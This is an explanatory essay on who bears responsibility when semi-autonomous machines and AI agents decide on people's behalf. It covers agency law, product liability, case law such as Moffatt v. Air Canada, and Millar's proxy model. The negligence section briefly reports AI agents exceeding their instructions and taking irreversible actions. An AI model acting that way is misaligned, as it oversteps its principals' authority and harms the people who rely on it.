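# Who answers when a machine decides for someone: responsibility for semi-autonomous systems acting as human proxies

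## Why more autonomous machines means more decisions made on someone's behalf

Philosophers and legal scholars who study responsibility for semi-autonomous systems ask who should answer when a machine makes a choice that a person would otherwise have made. Suppose a self-driving car is taking one passenger to work. On a narrow road it comes up behind a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The car can wait, which delays the passenger by a minute or two, or it can pass with little room to spare. It passes while the passenger, who has no say in the decision, is reading email. A human driver makes dozens of such judgements in a morning, each weighing a little of the driver's time against a little of somebody else's safety. In this case the car made the judgement on behalf of the passenger, who benefited from the time saved.

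A *proxy* is a person or thing that decides or acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called the *principal*. The familiar proxies are human, such as a relative who speaks for an unconscious patient. A proxy that settles a moral question, such as whose life to risk or whether to resuscitate, is a *moral proxy*. A *semi-autonomous system*, such as a self-driving car, is a machine that makes some decisions without continuous human input but within goals and limits people have set.

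It is harder to say who the car's principal is. The car may have acted for the passenger, who wanted to get to work, or for the manufacturer, which wants to avoid complaints about overcautious driving as well as lawsuits over risky driving. It may also have acted for the public, which has an interest in cyclists' safety. In *Proxy Prudence* (2014), Millar starts from this uncertainty and proposes to sort out responsibility by asking whom a robot acted for and whom it should have acted for.

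A machine can inform a grave decision without being anyone's proxy. Corti, a system for emergency call centres, estimates the risk that a caller is reporting a heart attack, and a human then decides what to do. The ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins used Corti to distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role delegated to one. Corti is in such a situation but has no such role. Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, accept the distinction but reply that engineers are building machines that function on their own anyway, and that what those machines do matters ethically even where nobody's life is at stake. The car in the example has a full moral role because no human makes the final decision to pass.

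### Two meanings of autonomy

Engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomy" for different things. In computer science, it tends to mean a system's ability to perform complex tasks by itself, in unpredictable surroundings and for long periods (*Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012). In moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on thoughts and motives that are her own and can control her behaviour in light of them. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) argues that an autonomous machine would necessarily be ethical, but he uses a sense of the word from ethics, and an engineer who calls a car autonomous does not mean that it will act ethically.

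Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017) traces two bad inferences to this mix-up: that a machine with engineering autonomy can itself be responsible, and that people are therefore less responsible for what it does. Engineering autonomy also varies by degree and by task. Some cars park themselves but otherwise need a driver, while others need no driver at all. A drone that lands itself has far less autonomy than one that picks its own targets. A military drone may take off, land on an aircraft carrier and fly between waypoints alone under normal conditions, yet still need an operator who watches it and understands its status when conditions become irregular.

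A machine needs only engineering autonomy to be a proxy, which makes it an unusual one by human standards. If a relative makes a bad decision for a patient, both the relative and whoever appointed them can be asked about it. The relative can also feel shame, or refuse the job. A machine "does not care for imprisonment or even disassembly", according to *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020). So when a machine replaces a human proxy, one fewer person can answer for the decision.

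### How autonomy multiplies proxies

The driver of an ordinary car sees a cyclist, judges the gap and acts, so the manufacturer never has to decide how the car should behave around cyclists. When the car drives itself, its behaviour follows from something people put in place earlier. Even slowing down and waiting is a choice that leaves somebody worse off. The owner may have chosen a setting, such as "relaxed" or "brisk", or an engineer may have written a minimum passing distance into the program. The behaviour may also come from training, which adjusts the car's software to fit many hours of recorded driving. Then perhaps nobody ever formulated a rule about cyclists, but people still picked the recordings, decided what counted as good driving, and judged the result fit for the road.

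That earlier answer replaces the one the driver would have given, so it stands in for somebody's decision whether or not anyone thought about whose. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents* describes a design in which the user must attribute the machine's action to a person, a family or a business, and cannot attribute it to the machine. The machine is then meant to produce the same outcome that this party would have produced, which is why the party can carry the responsibility. This reasoning holds only to the extent that the outcomes match, and in the car they may not, because the passenger might well have waited behind the cyclist.

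Somebody must decide beforehand how a machine will handle each kind of situation it meets without a person present, and each of these decisions adds a proxy relationship. Several features of autonomous machines increase the number of such decisions.

One reason machines decide on people's behalf is speed. When a child runs into the road, the car has a fraction of a second to react. No design can consult the passenger in that time, so a formal right to veto the car's decision changes little.

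The *Stanford Encyclopedia* notes that the designers of an automated decision system fix in advance how it will decide, rarely see the people it affects, and may affect them years later. Because of this distance, they may never hear those people object, whereas a driver who passes too close to a cyclist can hear the cyclist shout.

When one program controls many cars, setting a number in it looks more like writing a regulation than like driving. Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 cars on the road and each passes ten cyclists a day. The minimum passing gap set in the program then applies to a million encounters daily, far more than any driver's decision does. An engineer who reduces that gap by ten centimetres to please impatient customers makes the choice for every passenger in those cars and every cyclist they pass.

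Longer unsupervised work matters most for *AI agents*, software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through many steps, such as browsing, buying or writing code. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates how long each of a set of tasks takes a human expert, has the AI agent attempt them all, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR put it at around 50 minutes for the best models of March 2025, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to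 Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the earlier rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these figures measure how hard a task is, though people often misread them as the time an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon matters for proxies because long tasks involve choices that a principal cannot make in advance. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes problems that make sense only in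 light of the earlier repairs. Nobody knows those problems beforehand, so someone who hands over a week of such work also hands over every choice that comes up along the way, including which fault to leave alone, what to delete, and when the result is good enough.

The evidence is limited because most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and success criteria. At the 50% horizon, the agent also fails half the time. The results show what agents can do, not what people let them do. Agents seem weakest at the choices where a principal would most want good judgement. Faisal reports that METR also asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and that its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. An agent that can finish the checkable part of a long job will still face decisions that call for judgement,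 and it will make those too unless someone has told it to stop and ask.

### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose the car clips the cyclist, who breaks a wrist. "Who is responsible?" could mean at least five things, and people who disagree about machines are sometimes answering different questions.

| Kind | Meaning | In the cyclist's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal responsibility | A person's act or omission helped bring the outcome about | The engineer who set the gap, the passenger who ordered the trip, the lorry driver |
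| Blame | It is fair to hold the outcome against a person morally | Perhaps the engineer, if the gap was reckless; perhaps nobody |
| Duty to answer | A person or organisation owes an explanation and amends | The manufacturer, very plausibly, even if it did nothing wrong |
| Duty to oversee | A person must watch the machine, step in or correct it | The passenger, if the car requires supervision; the manufacturer, for the whole fleet |
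| Legal liability | A court can order a person or organisation to pay or can impose a penalty | Whoever the law of the place picks out |

The duty to oversee concerns what someone must do from now on. Blame concerns what has already happened, and so do the others, mostly, though people can settle in advance who will owe the explanation or the money. None of the five guarantees another. The lorry driver helped cause the accident by being there but did nothing wrong. Under *strict liability*, which requires no proof of fault, a manufacturer can be legally liable for harm without being to blame. Conversely, a passenger who saw the cyclist wobble and kept reading may deserve some blame that no court would act on.

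Millar objects that the usual approach stays too close to the first row. A strictly causal account traces events back from the broken wrist to whoever contributed to it. It does not consider that the car was acting for someone.

### Control and knowledge

Blame is the kind of responsibility that machines complicate most, because a person must meet certain conditions to be blamed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts share two long-standing ones. The first is control, meaning that the person could have influenced the outcome by acting differently. The second is knowledge, meaning that the person knew, or could reasonably have known, that the action might lead to harm. The encyclopedia adds a third, freedom to choose, which excuses people who acted under coercion. A human driver who squeezes past a cyclist normally has both control and knowledge at that moment,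 but a self-driving car separates the two, so that they belong to different people or arise at different times.

The passenger and the engineer each had part of the control that a driver used to have. The passenger chose to take the trip but could not control the pass unless the car offered a brake and enough warning to use it. The engineer set the gap, perhaps two years earlier, but had no control over this road, this lorry or this cyclist. In practice, control is divided among many more people, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of many hands. The standard case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Leveson and Turner, who investigated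 the accidents, concluded that it was hard to place the blame on any single person. Many people could have acted differently, and perhaps no one person's failing would have killed anybody without the others.

People can also lose control of a system because of how it was designed. *Approaching Ethical Guidelines for Data Scientists* (2019) describes a man whom an algorithm fired by mistake. No one at the company could stop the process once it had started. The data scientist who builds a model for such a system usually has no control over how the company uses it. The company, however, did have control over its choice to use a dismissal process without a way to stop it.

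Knowledge is divided in a similar way. The passenger probably doesn't know the minimum gap the car leaves when passing a cyclist, and may never have wondered whether there was one. Professionals who rely on a machine may not understand it either. Judges in several American states have used software scores of a defendant's risk of reoffending in sentencing and parole, and a 2016 investigation showed that they did not fully understand how the software produced the scores, partly because the method was a trade secret. The engineer knows the gap, or can at least measure it in a trained system, but knows nothing about this particular cyclist. The manufacturer, unlike any driver, knows that some of a million passes a day will go wrong, and can tell from its records roughly how many. It can therefore foresee that accidents will happen, though not which ones, and that may be enough to blame it for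 a gap that was too small.

What people can reasonably be expected to know also changes with experience. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, a program that copies itself, and lost control when it spread much faster than expected. Whether the programmer was negligent is debatable, but nobody would accept ignorance of that risk as an excuse from a programmer today. Makers and users of new machine proxies can likewise plead ignorance only until experience has made the risks known.

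Some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when nobody meets the conditions for blame. The law, however, can assign a loss without blaming anyone. Agency rules bind people to what their authorised representatives do. Liability rules make employers pay for their employees' wrongs and manufacturers pay for defective products, and ownership rules can make the keeper of a dangerous thing answer for the harm it does. None of these rules requires that the passenger saw the cyclist or that the engineer foresaw the lorry. People disagree about whether such rules are enough for machine proxies or whether a machine that decides for someone needs a new model of responsibility.

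## The view that existing rules of agency, liability and ownership are enough

Many lawyers think that machine proxies need no new model of responsibility. Courts already decide who is liable when an employee, a company, an animal or a product causes harm, and they can do so without deciding whether the animal or product deserves blame. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that programs are not responsible actors and that the "real parties in interest" are always human beings, so the law has to decide which people should answer for using a program, and under what conditions. Dickinson goes further and argues, with examples from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, that protecting future technology from the law is more important than strengthening the law to deal with it.

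For this view to be right, the rules of agency, liability and ownership must together ensure that somebody pays for every serious harm. No single rule has to cover every case, because an injured person can often sue under several at once.

### Agency

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as a hotel's buyer or a client's lawyer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) summarises American case law, and courts often follow it although it does not bind them. Under its definition, one person (the principal) and another (the agent) both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. An agent in this sense is a person or a company, so software sold as an "AI agent" does not automatically count.

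Agents can bind their principals by contract. If the hotel's buyer orders 500 chairs, the hotel owes the money. Principals can also be liable for injuries their agents cause. *Vicarious liability* is legal liability for another's wrong because of one's relationship to them, and employment is the main example. When a delivery driver runs a red light on the way to a customer and hits someone, the employer pays, even if it chose and trained the driver well.

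Both have limits. The buyer binds the hotel only when acting within the *scope of authority* (the acts the principal has permitted) or when the hotel has led the seller to believe that the buyer had permission. The employer pays only for harm the driver causes in the course of the job, which would not include a crash while taking the van to a music festival.

Principals rarely spell out the full scope of an agent's authority. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the example of a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 to invest and asks it to earn $1 million within a few months by selling things online. The user has not said which platform to use, what to sell, which customers to target or what marketing is acceptable. A human agent with the same instruction would have to infer reasonably what the principal wanted, and the law judges that inference by what the agent reasonably believed. This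 test is awkward to apply to software because, as Kolt notes, researchers still cannot reliably establish what an AI agent "knows".

The *Restatement* states, in a comment Kolt quotes, that a program cannot be a principal or an agent, because at present "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This follows from the definition of agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, in which the agent owes the principal a loyalty that the principal can enforce in court. A program cannot consent or owe anybody anything, and it has no money to pay damages.

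On this view, contract questions are easy to settle because a user who lets a program order groceries has placed the order, much as if the user had typed it. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which two parties' programs can form a contract even if no human knew what the programs were doing.

Accident victims are worse off if the law treats a machine as an instrument rather than as an employee. An employer pays for the harm a careless driver causes, however careful the employer was, while the owner of an instrument that causes harm usually pays only if the owner was careless or some special rule applies. A firm that replaced its drivers with machines could therefore owe less for the same injuries.

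Kolt finds the comment rather weakly supported, because it relies on a single article from 2000 and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. Its words "at present" also leave room for a different rule later. Communications of the ACM has published the opposite argument, that the law should recognise sophisticated programs as agents to protect the people who use and deal with them. Suppose an AI agent orders a thousand pizzas on a vague instruction about lunch. If the program is an instrument, the user seems to owe for all of them. If it is a legal agent, the user can argue that the order exceeded its authority and that the pizzeria should have realised this.

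Other scholars want the results of agency law without calling software a person. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, would treat a machine as a servant whose principal pays for the harm it does, without proof of fault. Lior concedes that there is "something inherently false" about the comparison but defends it on the basis of its effects. A machine has no assets, like an employee too poor to be worth suing, so somebody else has to pay, and the principal is best placed to train it, supervise it and buy insurance. Liability without fault also makes principals think about how much they use the machine, because an operator who takes every reasonable precaution but doubles the number of trips will roughly double the accidents without being negligent.

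Someone still has to identify the principal. Lior compares an Israeli statute, which emphasises who sent the agent on the task, with the American approach, which looks at who can control and guide the agent. Lior prefers control because a machine, unlike a human agent, is always working for somebody. Courts would assess each accident separately, weighing who supervised the machine, who monitored it and who could have changed what it did. The principal will more often be the designer or manufacturer while a technology is new, and more often the owner or operator later. If several people qualify, all of them are liable "jointly and severally", which means the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them.

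Ayres and Balkin address legal rules that depend on what the defendant knew or intended. A program has no intentions in the human sense, so a company could escape those rules by having a program do the work. To prevent this, they would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and would hold the people behind it to standards that don't depend on anybody's state of mind. They argue that this would not be unfair, using defamation as an example. American law makes a politician who sues for defamation prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, because people who feared being sued for honest mistakes would say less. A program has no such fear, so that reason for the protection doesn't apply to it. The general principle is that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a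 human one. For example, a firm that uses software to manage a client's savings would owe the client the highest standard of care, just as a human trustee would.

Kolt uses agency law as a source of ideas and does not propose applying it to software directly. One idea is that a principal can be liable for its own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A comparable rule for AI would cover the companies that design and deploy the systems as well as the people who use them. Kolt would divide liability among them by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

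Control is the hardest problem for this view. In ordinary agency law, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that operators of AI programs could then avoid liability by failing to control them. Simon Chesterman argues that agency law helps least where machines are fastest, most autonomous and hardest to understand, because principals do not answer for acts beyond an agent's authority. Lior's proposal removes the need to prove fault but still identifies the principal by control, which is harder the less control anyone has. Kolt's test copes better, since a company may be able to prevent harm without exercising any control at the time, but it rests on prevention and money and owes little to agency law.

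Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic, although they too think it a mistake to apply agency law directly. They use it as a list of harms and ask how software engineering can prevent them. AI agents mostly deal with shops and banks through APIs, the fixed interfaces through which programs send each other requests, and whoever runs the interface decides which requests it accepts. A pizzeria could reject any online order above fifty pizzas, which is a better safeguard than suing somebody after an agent orders 1,000. But the pizzeria has to anticipate the problem, and a robot on a pavement has no such interface with the people walking there.

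### Moffatt and Mobley

Courts have so far readily rejected the argument that a machine acted by itself. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's employees later said the airline did not allow this, and Moffatt claimed the difference in fare.

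Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, because the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* adds that, according to the tribunal, the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $812.02.

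The tribunal treated the chatbot as the airline's instrument, much as the *Restatement* would, and found the airline itself negligent, so it did not need vicarious liability. This is good evidence that ordinary law can handle a machine that speaks for a company. But the case was easy, because the airline's name was on the website and the chatbot only gave information. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

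In *Mobley v. Workday*, the machine took part in the decision itself. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used an applicant-screening platform made by Workday, a software firm. Every company rejected him, often within minutes and often before anyone there had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination.

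Workday argued that the discrimination statutes cover employers and that it was not Mobley's employer. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the case go ahead. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent, because the employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Under these statutes an employer's agent counts as an employer. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the court wanted to avoid loopholes in liability, and that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported the agency theory.

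The agent in this theory is Workday the company. The software has no legal standing of its own, so the ruling is compatible with the *Restatement*. The ruling also reaches a defendant that Lior's approach might miss. Lior concludes that when a hiring algorithm selects only one segment of the population, the company using it should alone pay if it chose the criteria. Mobley sued the supplier, Workday, which may have screened the same applicant for dozens of employers.

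No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to represent other applicants aged forty or over in a collective action on age discrimination, but lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describe this as the first of two steps, with a low bar. The judge will examine the evidence more closely if Workday later asks to break up the group. Mobley filed a third amended complaint in March 2026. In June the court ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss, but lawyers at Duane Morris note that this was not a final ruling on the merits. The case therefore supports the claim that agency law can reach the maker of a machine proxy, but it does not yet show that a victim can win that way.

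### Negligence and defective products

Liability law applies regardless of whom the machine was acting for. Under negligence, the victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the harm. The careless party pays damages, whether that is the maker, the operator or a user who ignored warnings.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. This weakens the defence that nobody could have foreseen what the machine did. There are now published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions and doing irreversible things, so a company that deploys one ought to know that this can happen, and the unpredictability is part of the risk it took. The paper defends negligence law on this point even though it argues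 that existing law leaves a large gap in attributing what AI agents do. Kolt is more doubtful, and questions whether a foreseeability requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict and observe.

Proof is a bigger problem, because a pedestrian hit by a robot would have to find out what the engineers did wrong, perhaps somewhere in months of training, from records that the maker holds. It is also not yet clear what reasonable care requires. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A ruling in that case might help define the standard.

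Under strict product liability, even a careful manufacturer must pay if the victim shows that its product was defective and caused the harm. In practice, the difference from negligence can be smaller, because American courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness, which is close to asking whether the designer was reasonable. Ayres and Balkin would use this approach when a language model's output attributes made-up crimes to a real person. They compare the model to a defectively designed product because it doesn't check sources as a journalist would. If different companies trained the model, adapted it and offered it to the public, each would owe the victim a duty that fits its role.

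The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules with such products in mind. Member states must transpose Directive (EU) 2024/2853 into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software by itself was a product. The new directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

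The directive also covers machines that change after the sale. Blycha and colleagues point to the provision under which a court deciding whether a product is defective considers its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after it goes on the market. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they first sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from a software update under their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety.

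Victims must still prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes that easier. A court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries, it can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence could matter a good deal for machines that learn.

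The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would have helped neither Moffatt nor Mobley. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of duty caused what its AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims whose losses fall outside product liability therefore depend on each country's fault rules, and proving their claims is still mostly as difficult as before.

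California made a much narrower change. Its statute AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports. The statute would have barred Air Canada's argument. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. Courts must still work out which of the developers, modifiers and users should pay.

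### Owners and keepers

The oldest comparison is with animals. A dog acts on its own, often in ways its owner never wanted, and cannot pay for the damage it does, so the law makes its keeper pay. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous species such as a tiger is liable without proof of fault, and the keeper of an ordinary animal is liable in certain cases if the keeper knew of the trait that led to the injury. In Germany, the keeper of a pet is liable regardless of fault, while the keeper of a working animal can avoid liability by showing proper care.

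Some countries treat vehicles similarly. In Germany, the keeper of a car must pay for injuries its operation causes, even if the driver did nothing wrong, unless the cause was something like a natural disaster. The keeper must also carry insurance, so the victim can claim from an insurer that has the money to pay. It seems fair that keepers bear the risk, because they benefit from the animal or car and decide whether to have it and where it goes.

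The law on dog bites is perhaps the best evidence for the view that existing law is ready for autonomous machines. Nobody has to prove that the owner approved of the bite or that the dog intended it. Lior argues that owners, keepers and custodians are in effect principals, since each is the human in control of something that cannot pay for the harm it causes.

Unlike a dog breeder, the maker of a connected machine can change how it behaves remotely and overnight. After a software update, a machine that the owner has watched for a year may behave differently the next morning. The owner may be unable to inspect, test or refuse the update, and refusing may be unwise because updates also repair dangerous faults. Rules that depend on what the keeper knew run into similar trouble. The owner has seen only one machine, while the maker receives reports from all of them and may know about a dangerous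 tendency long before the owner does.

Lior discusses a related case in which a security robot patrolling a shopping mall ran over an infant. If the mall owned the robot, chose its route and could monitor it remotely, the mall was the principal. If the designer knew of the malfunction and had failed to update the software, the designer should share the liability, because the mall could not make that repair itself. The same reasoning should apply, with more force, to a maker whose update makes a machine worse.

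### A delivery robot after an update

Suppose a grocery shop owns a small robot that delivers orders along the pavement. The robot keeps at least 60 centimetres away from pedestrians. Customers complain that deliveries are slow, so the maker sends every robot it has sold an update that cuts this distance to 30 centimetres. The shop doesn't notice. The next afternoon, a man steps slightly to one side as the robot passes, and it knocks him over and breaks his ankle.

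Under the *Restatement*, the robot is the shop's instrument. The shop did not know about the change and took good care of the robot, so on this rule alone the man may get nothing from the shop, although he would probably have been paid if a clerk had run into him with a trolley. Lior's proposal would remove that difference. The shop chose the route and sent the robot out, and the maker controlled the gap, so both would be principals and the man could claim the full amount from either. The customer whose groceries were in the robot had no control over it and would owe nothing.

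The man's strongest negligence claim is against the maker, whose engineers may not have tested the new gap on crowded pavements, or may have tested it and ignored the results. If the shop had seen several near misses that day and kept the robot running, it was careless too. In California, AB 316 would stop both from arguing that the robot caused the harm by itself.

The new European directive would help the man further, if the maker sold the robot after the rules took effect. The maker could not defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory, because it controlled the later update. But the man would still have to prove a defect, and the robot did not obviously malfunction, since it kept the distance its maker had chosen. A court would have to decide whether a robot that passes people at 30 centimetres is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. If it is, the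 maker owes him nothing under the directive.

In a country whose keeper rule covers the robot, the shop would pay as keeper, without any argument about engineers or responsibility gaps. Germany's rule may not cover it. German law has traditionally exempted vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 kilometres an hour, with a newer exception for certain autonomous vehicles, and a pavement robot may not clearly fit either description. If the shop does pay, it can try to recover the money from the maker, but the terms of sale may limit its claim. PYMNTS reports a law firm's warning that such contracts do not bind consumers, but they can bind a shop, and a small shop has little power to negotiate them.

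The man will probably be paid by somebody, and the shop and the maker, or their insurers, will argue about the rest. The view that existing rules are enough is therefore fairly convincing for compensation, provided that legislators keep making repairs like the European one and the victim can find a defendant. The robot has the shop's name on its side, but an AI agent operating online may not carry anyone's name. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that companies, temples and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace, whereas an AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position. Making the machine a legal person would not supply one. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) likewise argues that attributing a machine's conduct to people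 achieves the practical aims of proposals for personhood.

None of these rules specifies what gap the maker's engineers should choose. Liability mostly puts a price on the choice. Suppose the narrower gap brings in an extra €300,000 a year through faster deliveries and causes two more broken ankles, at €50,000 each. The maker can compensate both victims in full, keep the 30-centimetre gap and still come out €200,000 ahead. A defender of existing law can rightly answer that courts set a minimum standard, because they will call a gap defective or negligent if it is too small. But courts apply that standard after somebody has been hurt. If any gap from 30 centimetres upwards is lawful, someone still has to weigh customers' time against pedestrians' injuries, and the law has not settled whose preferences should count.

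The existing rules also leave open who is to blame. When the shop pays as keeper, nobody has found that it did anything wrong, and it would be odd for the man to resent a grocer who didn't know that the robot had changed. The manager who asked for faster deliveries and the engineer who typed in the new number may never be mentioned, especially if the insurers settle early. One can reply that courts exist to compensate people and that blame is a matter for morality. On that view, the claim that existing rules are enough is only about money, and the man may also want to know who chose the figure of 30 centimetres.

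Desai and Riedl encounter the same problem in engineering. They found that computer science has no counterpart to the legal duties of loyalty and of avoiding conflicts of interest, and they want developers to build those duties into the training of AI agents. They also observe that the word "responsible" raises the question "responsible to whom?" A robot loyal to the shop may pass closer to people than one loyal to everyone on the pavement, so somebody has to decide whom the robot should be loyal to before an engineer can build that loyalty in.

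## How the proxy model assigns responsibility

The first question in Millar's proxy model is whom a machine actually acted for, and the second is whom it should be loyal to. Designers can ask both questions while building the machine, and anyone sorting out responsibility can ask them again after something has gone wrong.

On Millar's view, a machine acts for whoever set it to behave as it did, so whom it acted for is mostly a question of fact. Whom it should have acted for is a moral question about who had the authority to choose that setting. If the person who chose it had that authority, the decision was theirs to make. Otherwise, they made a decision that belonged to someone else, and may have to answer for it even if the machine worked perfectly and nobody was careless.

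### The defibrillator

Millar's main example in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015) is an implanted defibrillator, which monitors the heartbeat and delivers electric shocks when it detects a life-threatening rhythm. Millar describes a fictional patient, Jane, whose experiences match those that real patients have reported. Jane receives a defibrillator after a heart attack. Three years later, in a meeting at work, she feels lightheaded, and then feels as if a horse is repeatedly kicking her in the chest. In hospital, the doctors tell her that the device performed perfectly and saved her life.

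Without the defibrillator, a colleague would have had to call an ambulance, and paramedics would have had to work out what was wrong and decide what to do. The device replaces all of these people, which is an advantage as long as Jane wants to survive the next attack.

Millar continues the story in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016). Almost ten years after receiving the device, Jane is dying of pancreatic cancer. She asks the staff not to restart her heart if it stops, and to switch off the defibrillator so that she doesn't have to fear being shocked as she dies. Her medical team agrees not to resuscitate her, but the physician who oversees the device refuses to switch it off, regarding this as a kind of assisted suicide. The device is therefore still set to shock her heart to keep her alive, although her medical team has agreed to let her die.

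Jane has delegated to the device both the work of resuscitation and the moral decision whether to resuscitate her. The work requires leads, a battery and software, but the decision depends only on a switch, the simplest part of the machine. The device will attempt resuscitation unless the switch is off, in which case her refusal is respected.

Suppose Jane's heart fails and her defibrillator shocks her repeatedly in her last minutes. A causal account can list the physician's refusal to turn the device off among the causes, along with the surgeon's skill and the manufacturer's sound engineering, but it gives no particular reason to single out the refusal. The proxy model does, because the device acted for the physician when it should have acted for Jane, who was competent and was the one dying. The physician must therefore answer for overriding her. The designer may also have to answer for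 giving the physician sole control of the switch.

The same questions lead to different results when the setting comes about in other ways. In every row below, the device ought to act for Jane.

| How the setting came about | For whom the device acts | Who answers for what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jane learns what the device does and asks for it to be on | Jane | Jane for the choice; her doctors for explaining it properly |
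| The device arrives switched on and nobody tells Jane it can be off | Whoever chose the default | The designer and doctors for leaving her out |
| Jane asks for it to be off and the physician refuses | The physician | The physician for overriding her |
| Jane asks for it to be off and the physician agrees | Jane | Jane for the choice; the physician for carrying it out correctly |

Jane might well have chosen to keep the device on, in which case the default did her no harm. The second row would still apply, because Millar holds that leaving users out of such a decision is wrong even when the machine does what they would have wanted.

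The designer must therefore give the device a switch and make sure the patient knows about it. Millar also wants the patient to have as much control over the switch as is reasonable, and would rather have users explicitly turn on a morally important mode than get it by default. Designers can't avoid the question of resuscitation, since they also decide it by leaving out the switch.

Many real defibrillators also pace the heart, which can relieve the symptoms of heart failure. According to the Catholic Health Association's *Implantable cardiac devices at life's end*, doctors can turn off the shocks and the pacing separately. With a single switch, Jane would have had to give up the comfort of pacing to avoid the shocks, so the number of settings is also a moral choice. The association also lists a do-not-resuscitate order as a reason to deactivate a defibrillator, so Jane's physician is at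 odds with its guidance.

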